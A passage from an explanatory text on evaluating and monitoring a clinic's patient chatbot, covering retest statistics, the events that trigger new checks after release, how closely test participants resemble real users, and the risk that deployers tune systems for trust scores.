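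The clinic also considers showing the notice only when software detects an urgent symptom. In a trial with 200 urgent messages, the software misses 12, so the clinic decides to show the notice every time. People may stop reading a notice they see every day, but most patients will use this chatbot only a few times a year.

The retest needs 240 new patients, because the first group has already thought about the question. This time 11 answer wrongly, the true share is probably between about 3 and 8 per cent, and the chatbot passes. Average trust has fallen slightly, but this is no reason for concern, since some of the earlier trust probably depended on expecting a quick reply.

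If the clinic kept retesting the same chatbot, the chatbot would eventually pass by luck. If the true share stayed at 10 per cent, ten tests would give about a one in four chance of at least one pass. The clinic therefore decided beforehand to allow only one retest, and only after a real change to the chatbot.

### Monitoring after release

The audit and the field test describe the chatbot as it was on the day of release. Under the GDPR, the clinic must review its impact assessment when the risk changes, so it lists in advance the events that will start a new round of checks.

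| Event | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or gives the chatbot a memory | Repeats the security tests and the field test |
| The supplier changes its storage rules or brings in another company | Repeats the audit of data flows and updates the impact assessment |
| Someone rewrites the notice about replies | Repeats the field test |
| The chatbot becomes available in another language | Checks the translation and runs a field test with people who speak it |
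| A patient waits for a reply to an urgent message | Switches off typed messages that day and investigates |
| More than 15 of 240 patients are wrong about reply times in a half-yearly survey | Finds the cause, fixes it and repeats the field test |

Between surveys, a nurse who already reads the messages each morning counts how many should have been phone calls. The clinic keeps the count but no extra copies of the messages. If monitoring required more people to read patients' chats, it would increase the privacy risk the clinic is trying to control.

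The nurse's count includes patients who typed an urgent message instead of phoning, but not patients who avoided the chatbot because they distrusted it. The half-yearly survey should therefore go to a random sample of all patients, including those who have never used the chatbot.

### Whether test participants behave like real users

One objection to such an evaluation is that its participants, like those in HAT-Lab, have nothing of their own at stake. The clinic's participants were real patients, but their chest pain was a scenario printed on a card. Someone in actual pain might read the notice less carefully or phone at once without opening the chatbot.

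This makes a pass less convincing than a failure. A pass shows only that the chatbot works under favourable conditions, since people in a quiet room probably read more carefully than they would at home. If 28 per cent misunderstand the chatbot even there, the clinic has little reason to hope that fewer will at home.

The clinic can reduce the remaining doubt by releasing the chatbot in stages. It might offer the chatbot to 2,000 patients for the first two months and have a nurse read their messages every evening and at weekends, without advertising this. If the nurse finds far more urgent messages than the field test suggested, the test was too optimistic. A group this small would probably send fewer than ten urgent messages in two months, so this stage could reveal a large problem but not confirm a rate of 5 per cent.

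### When the deployer profits from trust

The other objection is that companies gain from high trust scores and will design for them. ARIA's trees are vulnerable to this. If the developer of the TV Spoilers application had made it more charming, the field testers' score might have fallen from 5.00 to 2.00. With everything else unchanged, the overall risk score would then have fallen from 4.29 to 3.55, although the application would have revealed just as many spoilers.

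Greenberg and colleagues argue that their trees may discourage such gaming because anyone can see which answers produced a score. That helps only if the organisation publishes the whole tree. The clinic's conditions are harder to game because they count false beliefs, so a charming chatbot that leaves patients wrongly expecting a quick reply would still fail. But a company could pick easy statements or write the conditions after seeing the results, so it should date the conditions and give a copy to someone who gains nothing from the release, such as a patients' representative or the buyer of the system.

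Measuring also carries a legal risk for the company. If the clinic had found 67 mistaken patients and released the chatbot anyway, a patient could have used the clinic's own report in a lawsuit. Some companies may therefore prefer not to measure, but in the United States ignorance offers limited protection because the FTC does not have to prove intent.
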